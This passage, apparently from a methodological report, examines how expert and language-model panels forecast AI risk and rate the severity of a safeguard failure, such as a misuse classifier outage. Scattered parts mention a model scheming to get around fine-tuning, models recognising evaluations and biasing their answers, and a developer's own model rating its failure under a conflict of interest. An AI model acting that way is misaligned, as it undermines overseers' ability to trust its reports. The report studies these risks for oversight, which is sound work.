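The forecasters lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk in 2028 only a little, considering they had just learned that the success rate with models was a fifth of what the median forecaster expected. They lowered their estimates of what novices could do by much more, which suggests that they saw only a weak connection between the two. The small change may still be reasonable, because the trial tested novices with 2025 models, while the risk in 2028 also depends on trained biologists, better models and accidents.

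Their estimates also moved closer together. The middle half of the first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The second time, the range was notably narrower. The institute suggests that seeing the trial's results and the other forecasts led to greater consensus. Participants saw both at once, so nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from evidence rather than copying.

The forecasters may now have adjusted too far, perhaps by anchoring on the 5.2% result. They expect 7% of people with models to succeed if someone repeats the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030, although models had improved quickly before the trial and have kept doing so since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for newer models or better tools.

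### Forecasts of what models can do

Experts' forecasts of when models will pass a test have more often been too late than too early. In the 2025 biorisk study, most participants expected no language model to match a top team of virologists on a test about failed experiments until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also gained a second ability in the study, answering long questions about creating biological threats.

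Conditional forecasts can differ from forecasts made after the condition is met. Experts in the same study put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists, five times their forecast without that condition. But after o3 had matched the virologists, the people who forecast the laboratory trial gave a median of 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and the second was asked about a slightly broader outcome. A test result may also seem more alarming as a hypothetical than after months without visible harm.

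A 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters provides a larger set of results, with known answers to 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI results from the tournament, three on language-model tests and one a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the results that occurred a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

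Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend. A severity panel should be tested in a similar way, for example by comparing the experts' accuracy with that of a mechanical rule such as "the same rate of misuse as in the last outage".

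#### A survey that mostly got the scores right

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that doesn't fit so neatly. At around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the best AI scores on five tests by the end of the year:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
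| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Most participants had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They were probably more inclined than most experts to predict fast progress, which may be why they did well.

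The largest error was on Cybench, the test to which SaferAI tied its questions about attackers. Some respondents had noted that its puzzles were hard but had not checked how fast scores were rising. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk from medium to high. Their median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI attributes the error mainly to forecasters underestimating how much models could help non-experts.

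### How much of a pattern there is

Together, these results suggest that experts underestimate how well models will do on tests and overestimate how much they will help novices. A plausible reason is that a record test score is the best result any developer achieves, often after much effort to improve on that test, while the laboratory trial measured the average of 77 novices. Many of them didn't know what to ask or couldn't recognise a wrong answer. Both participants and forecasters might find it hard to see how much of a model's ability novices fail to use.

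But the second half of the pattern rests on a single trial with nine successes. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments too, so the error may have little to do with AI. The tournament's participants were also too optimistic about technology that has to work in the physical world. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

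By contrast, forecasters underestimated practical help when they predicted OpenAI's risk rating, but that rating was a company's decision and may reflect caution as much as measured help. The survey's respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting $16 billion a year for three leading developers when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found more use for the models than the forecasters expected, although revenue is weak evidence of what an amateur can do in a laboratory.

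The first half is supported by more cases, but fewer independent ones than it seems. The four AI results in the tournament all came from the same few years of rapid progress. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would probably have got all four wrong, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives the combination a chance of about 3 in 100,000, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

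A severity panel would therefore be wrong to correct every estimate by a fixed amount, such as by halving the chance that an attacker benefits. The attackers who matter are also unlikely to be average novices. In the invented finding, the capable group might cause most of the added harm, and no trial described here tested people like that.

### The classical model and AI

Studies could give more weight to experts who have been more accurate, but no published AI risk study appears to have done so using Cooke's classical model. SaferAI gave each expert an equal chance of selection in its nine models, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

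The nearest example comes from ordinary cybersecurity. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) used the classical model to score security experts before combining their judgments about attacks. One seed question asked how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the previous year. Such a question is easy to write, but the answer depends on what counts as a new type, and an expert may know the ransomware market well without having read that year's count.

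*Scalable Delphi* (2026) applies a similar idea to panels of language models, scoring them on questions with checkable answers because nobody can observe the risks themselves. Checking language models' risk estimates against real outcomes is still "a key unresolved challenge" according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). It adds that groups of human experts disagree so much that even their estimates are an uncertain standard.

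Some evidence suggests that the classical model's scores can detect real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers scored significantly better than students on technical questions, for both calibration and information. But teachers answer such questions every day. The virologists in the laboratory forecast knew the techniques far better than the superforecasters did, but gave worse forecasts of how many beginners would master them. Seed questions about virology would therefore have given the most weight to the group that forecast the success rates worst.

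### Possible seed questions for safeguard failures

Like Hanea and Nane, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) prefers seed questions about future events in the experts' own field, but it notes that questions from the field itself may be harder to write. For AI safeguards, four kinds seem possible:

| Seed question | When the answer arrives | What it resembles | Main weakness |
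|---|---|---|---|
| What share of Cybench tasks will a named model solve in results due next month? | In weeks | What the model can do for an attacker | Scores on different tests rise together |
| How many of 50 blocked requests will a hired team get past the repaired classifier in 40 hours? | In days or weeks | What a working classifier stops | Hired testers may not behave like criminals |
| How many accounts did the developer close for misuse within 90 days of an earlier outage? | Already in its records | The number of attackers | Counts only the misuse that someone noticed |
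| How many of the 1,200 flagged requests in the invented finding did the model refuse? | After the log search | What the other safeguards stopped | One set of logs yields few questions |

The second question is the most informative about the reference case. It fixes the team's time, so the result is always a number. If the question were instead how many hours the team needs, which would seem more natural, a team that gave up after 40 hours would give only "more than 40" as the answer, and the analyst might be unable to place that among an expert's quantiles.

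The fourth question takes almost no extra work, because the developer has already searched the logs. The answer in the invented finding is 900. The organiser has to ask the question before handing out the evidence pack, because the pack contains the result. The experts therefore have to rely on what they know about similar models.

The third is the closest to what the panel has to estimate and the hardest to obtain. A developer may have had only one or two earlier outages and may not want to disclose them. The count also depends on how hard its staff looked. An expert who correctly estimates that 12 accounts belonged to attackers scores badly if the developer noticed only three, so the question has to ask how many accounts the developer closed, and the background sheet has to describe the search.

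Evaluation results are far more plentiful, and an organiser could easily fill a list of 15 questions with them. But one unexpectedly strong model can raise the scores on all 15 tests at once, so an expert's errors on them may be correlated. If the correlation between her errors on any two questions is 0.3, then 15 questions are worth only about 2.9 independent ones for estimating her average error. This figure is only a rough guide to the effect on the calibration score, which treats the questions as independent. An expert could therefore get a very low score for one mistake repeated 15 times. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction, which can make the score less misleading but can't add the missing information. An organiser would therefore do better to use three or four questions of each kind.

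The mixture of outcomes also matters because someone who habitually expects little change scores well whenever little happens. A set of seed questions with only one kind of outcome would make this habit look like skill. The superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the experts on both the tournament's AI questions and the trial's success rates, but they did worse than the experts on the AI questions and better on the success rates.

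### From ordinary questions to rare harm

Experts who answer these questions accurately should also be accurate about parts of the invented finding. An expert who can predict how many accounts a developer closes after an outage probably has a useful idea of how many attackers there were. One who can predict the cost of ordinary break-ins should be able to judge the typical damage from a successful attack, though perhaps not the worst cases.

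The chance of extra damage is harder to check against outcomes. The panel put it at 2% per attacker, and an expert who put it at 0.2% would give a total ten times lower. If investigators could learn everything that 15 similar attackers did, there would be a 74% chance of finding no extra damage even if the true chance were 2%, and that result would fit both estimates. They would need to follow about 150 attackers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. For an epidemic with a yearly probability of 0.3%, it would take about 1,000 years to have the same chance of seeing one.

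Experts must also judge what would have happened with a working classifier, which nobody can observe directly. Skill at forecasting ordinary events may not be enough for this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters tested by the Forecasting Research Institute did significantly worse on questions about what would happen under a stated condition than on ordinary ones. People may not share that weakness, but it is a reason to include conditional questions among the seed questions.

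EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as predicted, but the forecasts erred systematically in some of the most consequential areas.

The tournament offers the most relevant test for AI and other catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, so accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones. In an earlier analysis of the tournament's biological questions, Bridget Williams and the institute called it an open question whether superforecasters' record on short-run questions would extend to longer-run ones. On one such question, whether disease would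 cause human extinction by 2100, seven biological risk experts gave a median probability of 1.01%, 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%.

The laboratory forecasts allow a similar check. The Forecasting Research Institute scored all 77 people on 12 questions whose answers had become known. The most accurate fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, but the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a roughly 70-fold difference.

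Performance weights would barely change a large panel's estimate of rare harm, because the accurate members disagree almost as widely as everyone else. In a panel of five, the weights could make the estimate much worse. The classical model often gives nearly all the weight to one or two people, and if accuracy on the seed questions is unrelated to views on rare harm, the choice of whose views count is more or less random. Weighting everyone equally would at least keep the panel's disagreement visible.

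If a standing pool had collected enough scores, the organiser of the invented panel could weight the experts by score on questions about the number of attackers and the damage per success, where similar questions have answers, and keep equal weights for the chance of extra damage. An expert could then have a different weight for each question, so SaferAI's practice of taking all the values in a simulation run from one expert would no longer work directly. The organiser would have to model the links between the answers separately, or use equal weights throughout and publish the weighted version as a check.

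To build up those scores, every panel should make a few predictions whose outcomes will soon be known. At the end of the final interview, the organiser can ask how many of the 90 accounts the developer will have closed for misuse after another 60 days, and how many of 50 test requests will get past the repaired classifier. Public forecasts can supply more questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes near-term predictions of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers losses from cybercrime and a smaller-scale AI harm event. If pool members answer the same questions, the organiser can compare their accuracy with a much larger group's.

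## Language models as panel members

Most of the six weeks planned for the invented finding would be spent recruiting five specialists, giving them time to read and bringing them together. A panel of language models needs almost none of that. In *Scalable Delphi*, first published in February 2026, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz say a three-round human Delphi usually takes three to four months. Their repeat of SaferAI's malware pilot with five simulated experts took 55 model calls, five minutes and $1.69.

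Models can also supply more estimates than people can. SaferAI needed thousands for its risk models, far more than its human experts could provide. An organiser can also change one fact and run a model panel again, whereas people remember their first answers. Lorenz and Fritz did this with an earlier expert study of melting ice sheets. When they gave a model panel measurements made after that study, the panel's median estimates of sea level rise fell by about 20%, though they don't claim that this was the right amount.

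### How a model panel works

The organiser writes several personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary experts, and starts a separate conversation with the model for each. The five in *Scalable Delphi* included a malware analyst, a network defence specialist and a compliance officer. All the simulated experts get the same evidence and go through Delphi rounds, in which another copy of the model summarises their answers. The organiser then averages the final estimates.

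The organiser can start a new conversation for each question, so that earlier answers can't anchor later ones, or ask all the questions in one conversation to keep the answers consistent. She also sets the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary at random. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found the answers too similar at a temperature of 0 and useless at 2, though settings between 1 and 1.75 gave much the same results. The spread of a model panel's answers therefore depends partly on a setting, so the organiser can't simply use it in place of the experts' uncertainty.

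### Predicting known test results

Lorenz and Fritz first tested model panels on numbers they could check. They used Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a set of 1,507 software flaws that AI systems try to exploit. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the remaining scores and asked for the missing one. One set of panels ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern:

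| Test | GPT-5.1, full information | Opus 4.1, full information | Either model, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (10 systems, three kinds of task) | 0.92 | 0.94 | about 0.82 |
| Cybench (16 systems) | 0.87 | 0.95 | near zero or negative |
| CyberGym (12 systems) | above 0.94 | above 0.94 | about 0.5 to 0.7 |

A correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true value. In a later revision of the paper, however, the average error on Cybench was below 5 percentage points for both models, so the panels' estimates were also roughly accurate.

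The simple rules used for comparison were weak. For Cybench and CyberGym, the rule predicted each system's score as the average of the other systems' scores. Leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest, so this rule always gives a correlation of exactly −1, and beating it proves little. On BountyBench, predicting the average for each kind of task gave a correlation of 0.79, and the models did modestly better.

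The last column of the table comes from a test of whether the panels use evidence. The correlations rose when Lorenz and Fritz added descriptions of the benchmark and the AI systems, and most of the gain on Cybench came from telling the panels which systems were involved. A severity panel must also respond to evidence, but the test doesn't show that it would adjust its ratings by the right amount when given an unfamiliar fact, such as a classifier being off for 14 days.

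These tests also asked each simulated expert only once, so they don't show whether sharing reasons and revising helps. And the panels always had at least 11 other scores to compare with, whereas a panel rating the invented finding would have no list of similar outages with known damage.

### Answers already in the training data

A model may do well on such a test because it saw the answers in training. Cybench appeared in August 2024, before either model's training data ended. It had the lowest correlation when model names were hidden and the largest gain when they were shown. Memorised scores would produce this pattern, since a model can't recall the score of an anonymous "Model J", although Lorenz and Fritz first argued that the pattern ruled out recall as an explanation for the results.

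The later revision has better evidence. When asked to estimate Cybench scores without seeing any other scores, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4. With the other scores available, the errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points. They were only slightly larger, at 5.3 and 6.7 points, for systems whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Memory therefore explains little of the models' success on this test.

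Training data can still distort a severity rating. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites a study in which models' estimates were biased towards situations well represented in their data. There are thousands of articles about famous ransomware attacks, but there may be none about a safeguard failure that had no consequences.

### Comparison with two human panels

The final answers of the two human groups in SaferAI's malware pilot differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Lorenz and Fritz gave their simulated experts the same puzzles and asked them for two rounds of estimates. GPT-5.1's answers differed by 5.0 points from those of Group A, the human group with the higher estimates. Opus 4.1's answers differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were mostly higher.

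GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to one human panel than the two panels were to each other. That is a low standard, because someone who always answered halfway between the panels would meet it, at only 8.3 points from each. GPT-5.1 must also have been at least 11.6 points from Group B, and nobody knows which group was right. Agreement with a human panel is weak evidence of accuracy when different models agree with different people. In earlier experiments, according to Murray and colleagues, SaferAI's own simulated experts resembled the more cautious humans.

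The models differed most from the humans on a puzzle that had taken the fastest team a long time but wasn't especially difficult. The human experts had noticed this and gave estimates of 30% to 39%, while the models gave estimates of 51% to 61%.

### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI ran its simulated experts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas. The prompts had the model break each benchmark task into steps, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and then give a final answer. SaferAI used only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

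Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with people only on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%, and their total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human figure.

The good agreement on probabilities doesn't help much, because three quantities that are each 54% too low make the total about ten times too low. Murray and colleagues accept that the results for their other eight models may be systematically too low. The human estimates may also have been too high.

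The simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, which could mean real agreement or too little variety. They also sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one able to solve only easier tasks. Those estimates can't be right, because the prompt described the more capable AI as able to solve the easier tasks too. The model may have given more weight to a task's relevance than to its position in the ranking. The human experts saw all five tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates for each harder task.

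SaferAI also tested whether the estimates changed when it described an AI's ability using Cybench instead of BountyBench. They differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, or 5.73% in relative terms, according to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues. This shows that the method is consistent, but its estimates could still all be wrong by the same amount. One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated values for implausible ones. A reviewer can spot a single strange value but may miss a set of values that look reasonable and are all too low.

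#### The same questions with other models

In their revision, Lorenz and Fritz put the ransomware questions to panels running on GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. These are the final medians for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

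Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. The choice of model alone changes the result almost 19-fold, more than the width of a middle band on the NRC's scale. Both model panels gave similar reasons for a limit on growth, including law enforcement and a saturated market, so a reviewer could not have learned from their explanations why the results differed.

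Of the two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 often gave lower estimates than the humans and Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, though the studies used different prompts. An organiser therefore can't correct a model panel by raising all its estimates by a fixed amount.

### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues used a model panel to estimate the probability that doubts about such an argument were justified. They created 50 simulated experts from 40 job descriptions, such as economist and policy analyst, and ran them on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

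The first test of the panel used 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all of which appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the site's and better calibrated, even though the human forecasters sometimes had more than six months of newer information. But good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40% of the events happened, someone who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing which events were more likely.

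Lorenz and Fritz cite another encouraging result, a 2024 study in which groups of language models did about as well as the combined forecasts of people. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that ForecastBench, a benchmark for comparing human and AI forecasters, has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. The AI forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute tested were also weaker on conditional questions, which a severity rating needs.

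Barrett and colleagues then ran the panel ten times on eight doubts about a template safety case, which argues that an AI system can't give cyberattackers meaningful help. The panel assigned probabilities between 62% and 73% to seven of the doubts, including one that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It assigned 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. The standard deviation between runs was 4 to 7 percentage points.

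Barrett and colleagues consider this consistency an advantage, but it shows only that another run would give a similar number. The variation between runs is also large compared with the differences between the first seven doubts, so their order means little. A safety case may need much finer estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that each part of a seven-part fragment must be 99.3% certain for the whole to be 95% certain.

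Another weakness of the averaging rule is that it gives more weight to simulated experts whose estimates change less between rounds, so one that never changed its estimates in response to arguments would get the most weight.

### Five personas and one model

Asking one model to play five experts may produce five versions of the same opinion. Lorenz and Fritz tested this by replacing their security expert personas with five identical superforecasters. The average answers changed by only 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. They conclude that the Delphi structure matters more than the personas, but the result could equally mean that the model would have given similar answers without any personas. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites another study in which expert personas improved the results.

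If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of five personas has 96% of the error of a single persona, and the average of 50 has 95%. Adding personas is easy, but it can't remove errors that come from the model.

The ransomware questions show how such an error can spread. A background sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks, although the study needed the average among victims who pay. The human experts worked from $550,000. In each model panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

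Discussion made the problem worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. After the mediator's summary, the one simulated expert that had started near $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it "was an outlier on the high side". Anonymous rounds are meant to discourage this deference to a group average. Across the ransomware study, about half of the models' explanations cited the panel's average or feedback, compared with fewer than 1% of the human experts'.

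The multiplication appeared only in the Opus 4.1 panel's reasoning traces, the intermediate text that the model produced before answering, and not in its written explanations. An organiser who uses a model panel should keep those traces, because the written explanations may leave out the step that determined the estimate.

### When a developer's own model rates its failure

In the invented finding, the developer's cheapest choice would be to ask its own model how much harm the classifier gap added. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a circularity in using language models to assess the risks of language models. It warns that more capable models may recognise when they are part of an evaluation, which could bias their answers. Using the developer's own model adds a conflict of interest, because the developer wants a low rating and trained the model that gives the rating.

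The studies described here don't show such a bias, but they weren't designed to look for it. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how useful AI would be to attackers, and its own Cybench score set the level that counted as state of the art. Its estimates were low, while Opus 4.1, also an Anthropic model, gave very high ones in the later study, and neither model had to judge a failure by Anthropic.

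A developer could test a model for bias by running the same questions twice, once with its own name in the evidence and once with a competitor's. Different answers would be a warning of bias, but matching answers would be less informative because the model might recognise the product from its description.

Repeated runs may be a bigger problem than loyalty. If each run has a one-in-five chance of putting the finding in a lower severity band, a developer that runs the panel ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one such result, and could report only that one. The organiser should therefore fix the model version, prompts, settings and number of runs in advance, and give the reviewer every output.

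Using another company's model avoids the direct conflict but may mean sending a competitor the details of a security failure. The developer could instead run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. In the revised *Scalable Delphi*, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 predicted benchmark results about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. However, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 came out after all three benchmarks, so their training data may include some of the answers.

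### Possible roles in a severity panel

For the invented finding, a model panel would be most useful before the human experts start. In the first week, the organiser can give several models a draft of her three questions and check how each model interprets them. If half the models count harmless students as attackers, she can fix the wording before it confuses a specialist. This use doesn't depend on the accuracy of the models' estimates.

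If a model drafts the estimates first, the panellists could anchor on its draft. Barrett and colleagues suggest showing human panellists the models' forecasts and reasons, which may raise possibilities the panellists have missed. The organiser should do this only after collecting the panellists' first private estimates, and should show the reasons before the numbers.

A model can also check the record by recalculating averages, looking for estimates that contradict an expert's stated reasons, and listing routes to harm that nobody mentioned. This might have caught the wrong averages in the INL guideline's worked example. False alarms do little harm, since a person can check each problem the model flags.

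Adding models to the panel requires more care. The five human estimates for the chance of extra damage averaged 3.3%. Suppose a model panel with five personas gives 0.2%. If the organiser counts it as one member, the average falls to about 2.8%. If she counts each persona separately, it falls to 1.75%, mostly because she has counted one opinion five times. It would be clearer to report the model panel's estimate next to the human one and investigate any large difference.

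Before giving a model any weight, the organiser can score it on seed questions. The developer's private logs are a good source, because an outside model can't have seen the answers in training. A model can answer hundreds of these questions, so its score would be much more reliable than one based on ten. As with people, a good score would be only weak evidence that its estimates of rare harm are accurate.

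Replacing all the human panelists with language models is hardest to justify when the rating matters most. Lorenz and Fritz suggest having people estimate the core quantities in a risk model and language models fill in the less important ones. The number of attackers in the invented finding is a core quantity, and the two model panels differed more than sixfold on a number of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that policymakers may trust an automated estimate less than a human one, even if the two are equally accurate.

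Models could more reasonably replace people in sorting large numbers of small findings. A developer with several hundred findings a year could use a model panel to identify which ones need human experts, then have a person check a random sample of those rated minor. If one in 20 of the minor ratings were wrong, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error.

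## Turning the panel's estimates into a rating

After the last round, the organiser of the invented panel has five sets of ranges for three quantities, but the developer wants a single severity band. She runs a simulation like SaferAI's on them. The results form a curve that shows how unsure the panel is about the expected added loss. This expected loss is an average, so it can be large even though the actual loss was most likely zero.

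Suppose the curve is lognormal, with a median of $0.4 million and a 95% quantile of $20 million. A lognormal curve becomes an ordinary bell curve when plotted on a scale of powers of ten. Multiplying several uncertain quantities tends to produce roughly this shape.

The upper value, the 95% quantile of the product, is much lower than the product of the three 95% quantiles because independent quantities are rarely that high all at once. For example, if the 95% quantiles were 24 attackers, an 18% chance and $75 million, their product would be $324 million, but the 95% quantile of the product would be only about $20 million.

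### From the curve to the bands

The median and the 95% quantile are enough to calculate the spread of a lognormal curve, σ:

σ = ln(20 / 0.4) / 1.645 ≈ 2.38

Here 1.645 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve to its 95% quantile. The spread then gives the mean:

mean = $0.4 million × exp(σ² / 2) ≈ $6.8 million

The developer's invented scale has limits at $0.1 million, $1 million and $10 million. To find the probability that the added loss is below $1 million, the organiser calculates ln(1 / 0.4) / 2.38, which is about 0.39. About 65% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.39 standard deviations above its middle, so the probability is 65%. The same calculation gives 28% for the lowest limit and 91% for the highest. Subtracting gives the probability of each band:

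| Band | Expected added loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | up to $0.1 million | 28% |
| Moderate | above $0.1 million, up to $1 million | 37% |
| Serious | above $1 million, up to $10 million | 26% |
| Critical | above $10 million | 9% |

The median puts the invented finding in the moderate band, while the mean makes it serious.

### Median or mean

The panel considers the true figure equally likely to be above or below the median, which here also falls in the most probable band. The median depends little on the extreme values, which experts estimate least accurately, but this also means it doesn't reflect how bad those values are. A rating based on the median would still be moderate if the 95% quantile were $2 billion.

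The mean fits the definition of severity as a difference in expected harm because it weights each possible figure by its probability. Means can also be added. Ten independent findings like this one would have a total expected loss of $68 million. Their medians would add up to only $4 million, even though the true figure for the worst of the ten would have an even chance of exceeding $14 million. A regulator comparing two developers' failures over a year therefore needs means.

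The mean's weakness is that it depends heavily on the upper tail of the distribution. About half of the $6.8 million comes from values above $100 million, which have a combined probability of only 1%. Raising the 95% quantile from $20 million to $26 million would raise the mean to $10 million, the lower limit of the critical band, and few experts could tell those two quantiles apart.

The organiser should therefore ask the panel whether the highest values are believable. An expected added loss of $100 million would require, for example, 20 attackers who each had a 10% chance of doing $50 million of extra damage. If the panel rules out expected losses above that and the organiser counts all higher values as $100 million, the mean drops to about $4.2 million, which is still serious.

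She could also use the probability of reaching a band. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims of this form, such as a stated chance that yearly damage will exceed a given sum. A rule might assign the highest band that the panel gives at least a 20% chance of being reached. The table shows how the three rules respond if the 95% quantile doubles while the median stays the same:

| Rule | 95% quantile of $20 million | 95% quantile of $40 million |
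|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.4 million: moderate | $0.4 million: moderate |
| Mean | $6.8 million: serious | $20 million: critical |
| Highest band with at least a 20% chance | 35% chance of at least serious: serious | 37% chance of at least serious: serious |

The 20% rule is more cautious than the median and more stable than the mean, but the 20% figure is arbitrary. Since the scale measures expected harm, the mean is the better main rule for the invented finding, provided the organiser checks the highest values and publishes the probabilities of all four bands. Using the mean, the finding is rated serious.

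### Fixing the rule in advance

The organiser has to choose the rating rule, like the rule for combining estimates, before anyone can see which band it gives. Before the panel meets, she gives the reviewer a note stating the rule, the band limits and how she will treat extreme values. The limits can affect the rating as much as the rule does. If the developer moved the limit between moderate and serious from $1 million to $7 million, the finding would be rated moderate even using the mean.

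The rule also reflects how cautious the developer or regulator wants to be. Cyberattack specialists have no special authority on that question, so they shouldn't settle it through their estimates.

Boring and colleagues and the NRC want experts to know how others will use their answers. But an expert who knows the exact band limits can lower an upper value just enough to keep it out of a band. A reasonable compromise is to explain the purpose of the rating at the start and reveal the limits only after the experts give their final estimates.

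### Voting for a band

The organiser could skip the calculation and ask the five experts to vote for a band. Medicine has a well-developed method of this kind, which the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) created in the mid-1980s to measure how often doctors perform unnecessary operations or fail to offer necessary ones. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure.

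The organisers review the research and write a list of patient descriptions, often hundreds, that combine symptoms, medical history and test results. For each description, panellists rate the operation from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). As in the IDEA protocol, they rate alone, discuss the group's ratings, and rate again without having to agree. The discussion takes place at a meeting that lasts a day or two.

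An operation counts as inappropriate for that kind of patient if the panel's median rating is 1 to 3, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and appropriate if it is 7 to 9. But if the panel disagrees, the operation counts as uncertain whatever the median. On a panel of nine, disagreement means that at least three people gave ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three gave 7 to 9.

A newer test works for panels of any size. It takes the distance between the 30% and 70% quantiles of the ratings and finds disagreement if this exceeds

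2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint of the two quantiles)

In one of the manual's examples, eight of 12 panellists give ratings of 1 to 3 and four give 7 or 8. The quantiles are 2.3 and 5.8, which are 3.5 apart. Their midpoint is 0.95 from 5, so the threshold is about 3.78. Because 3.5 is below that threshold, the ratings don't count as disagreement under the newer test. They do under the older test, because at least a third of the panel is at each end of the scale.

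Fitch and colleagues prefer the newer test's results in such cases, because most of the panel is at one end of the scale. For a severity rating, the older test is safer. If eight experts call a failure minor and four call it nearly critical, the four may have noticed a route to harm that the others missed. A severity scale also needs a separate label for disagreement, such as "disputed". The medical scale uses its middle band for this, but readers of a severity rating would take "moderate" to mean that the panel expected moderate harm.

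#### What votes can and cannot do

Direct ratings can turn out to be right. In 1984, a panel rated surgery to clear the carotid arteries in the neck, when only one randomised trial of the operation existed. Six more trials followed over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, these trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 patient descriptions, which covered about 30% of the operations that surgeons performed, and contradicted none of its ratings. But doctors, unlike experts on safeguard failures, see the outcomes of many of their cases.

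In the invented finding, a vote would hide whether each expert used the median or the mean. An expert who believed exactly the curve described above could honestly vote "moderate" or "serious", depending on which she used. Votes are also harder to update. If investigators later found that only two attackers had used the gap instead of four, the organiser could change one number in the estimates and recalculate the rating, but she would have to call the panel back if it had voted.

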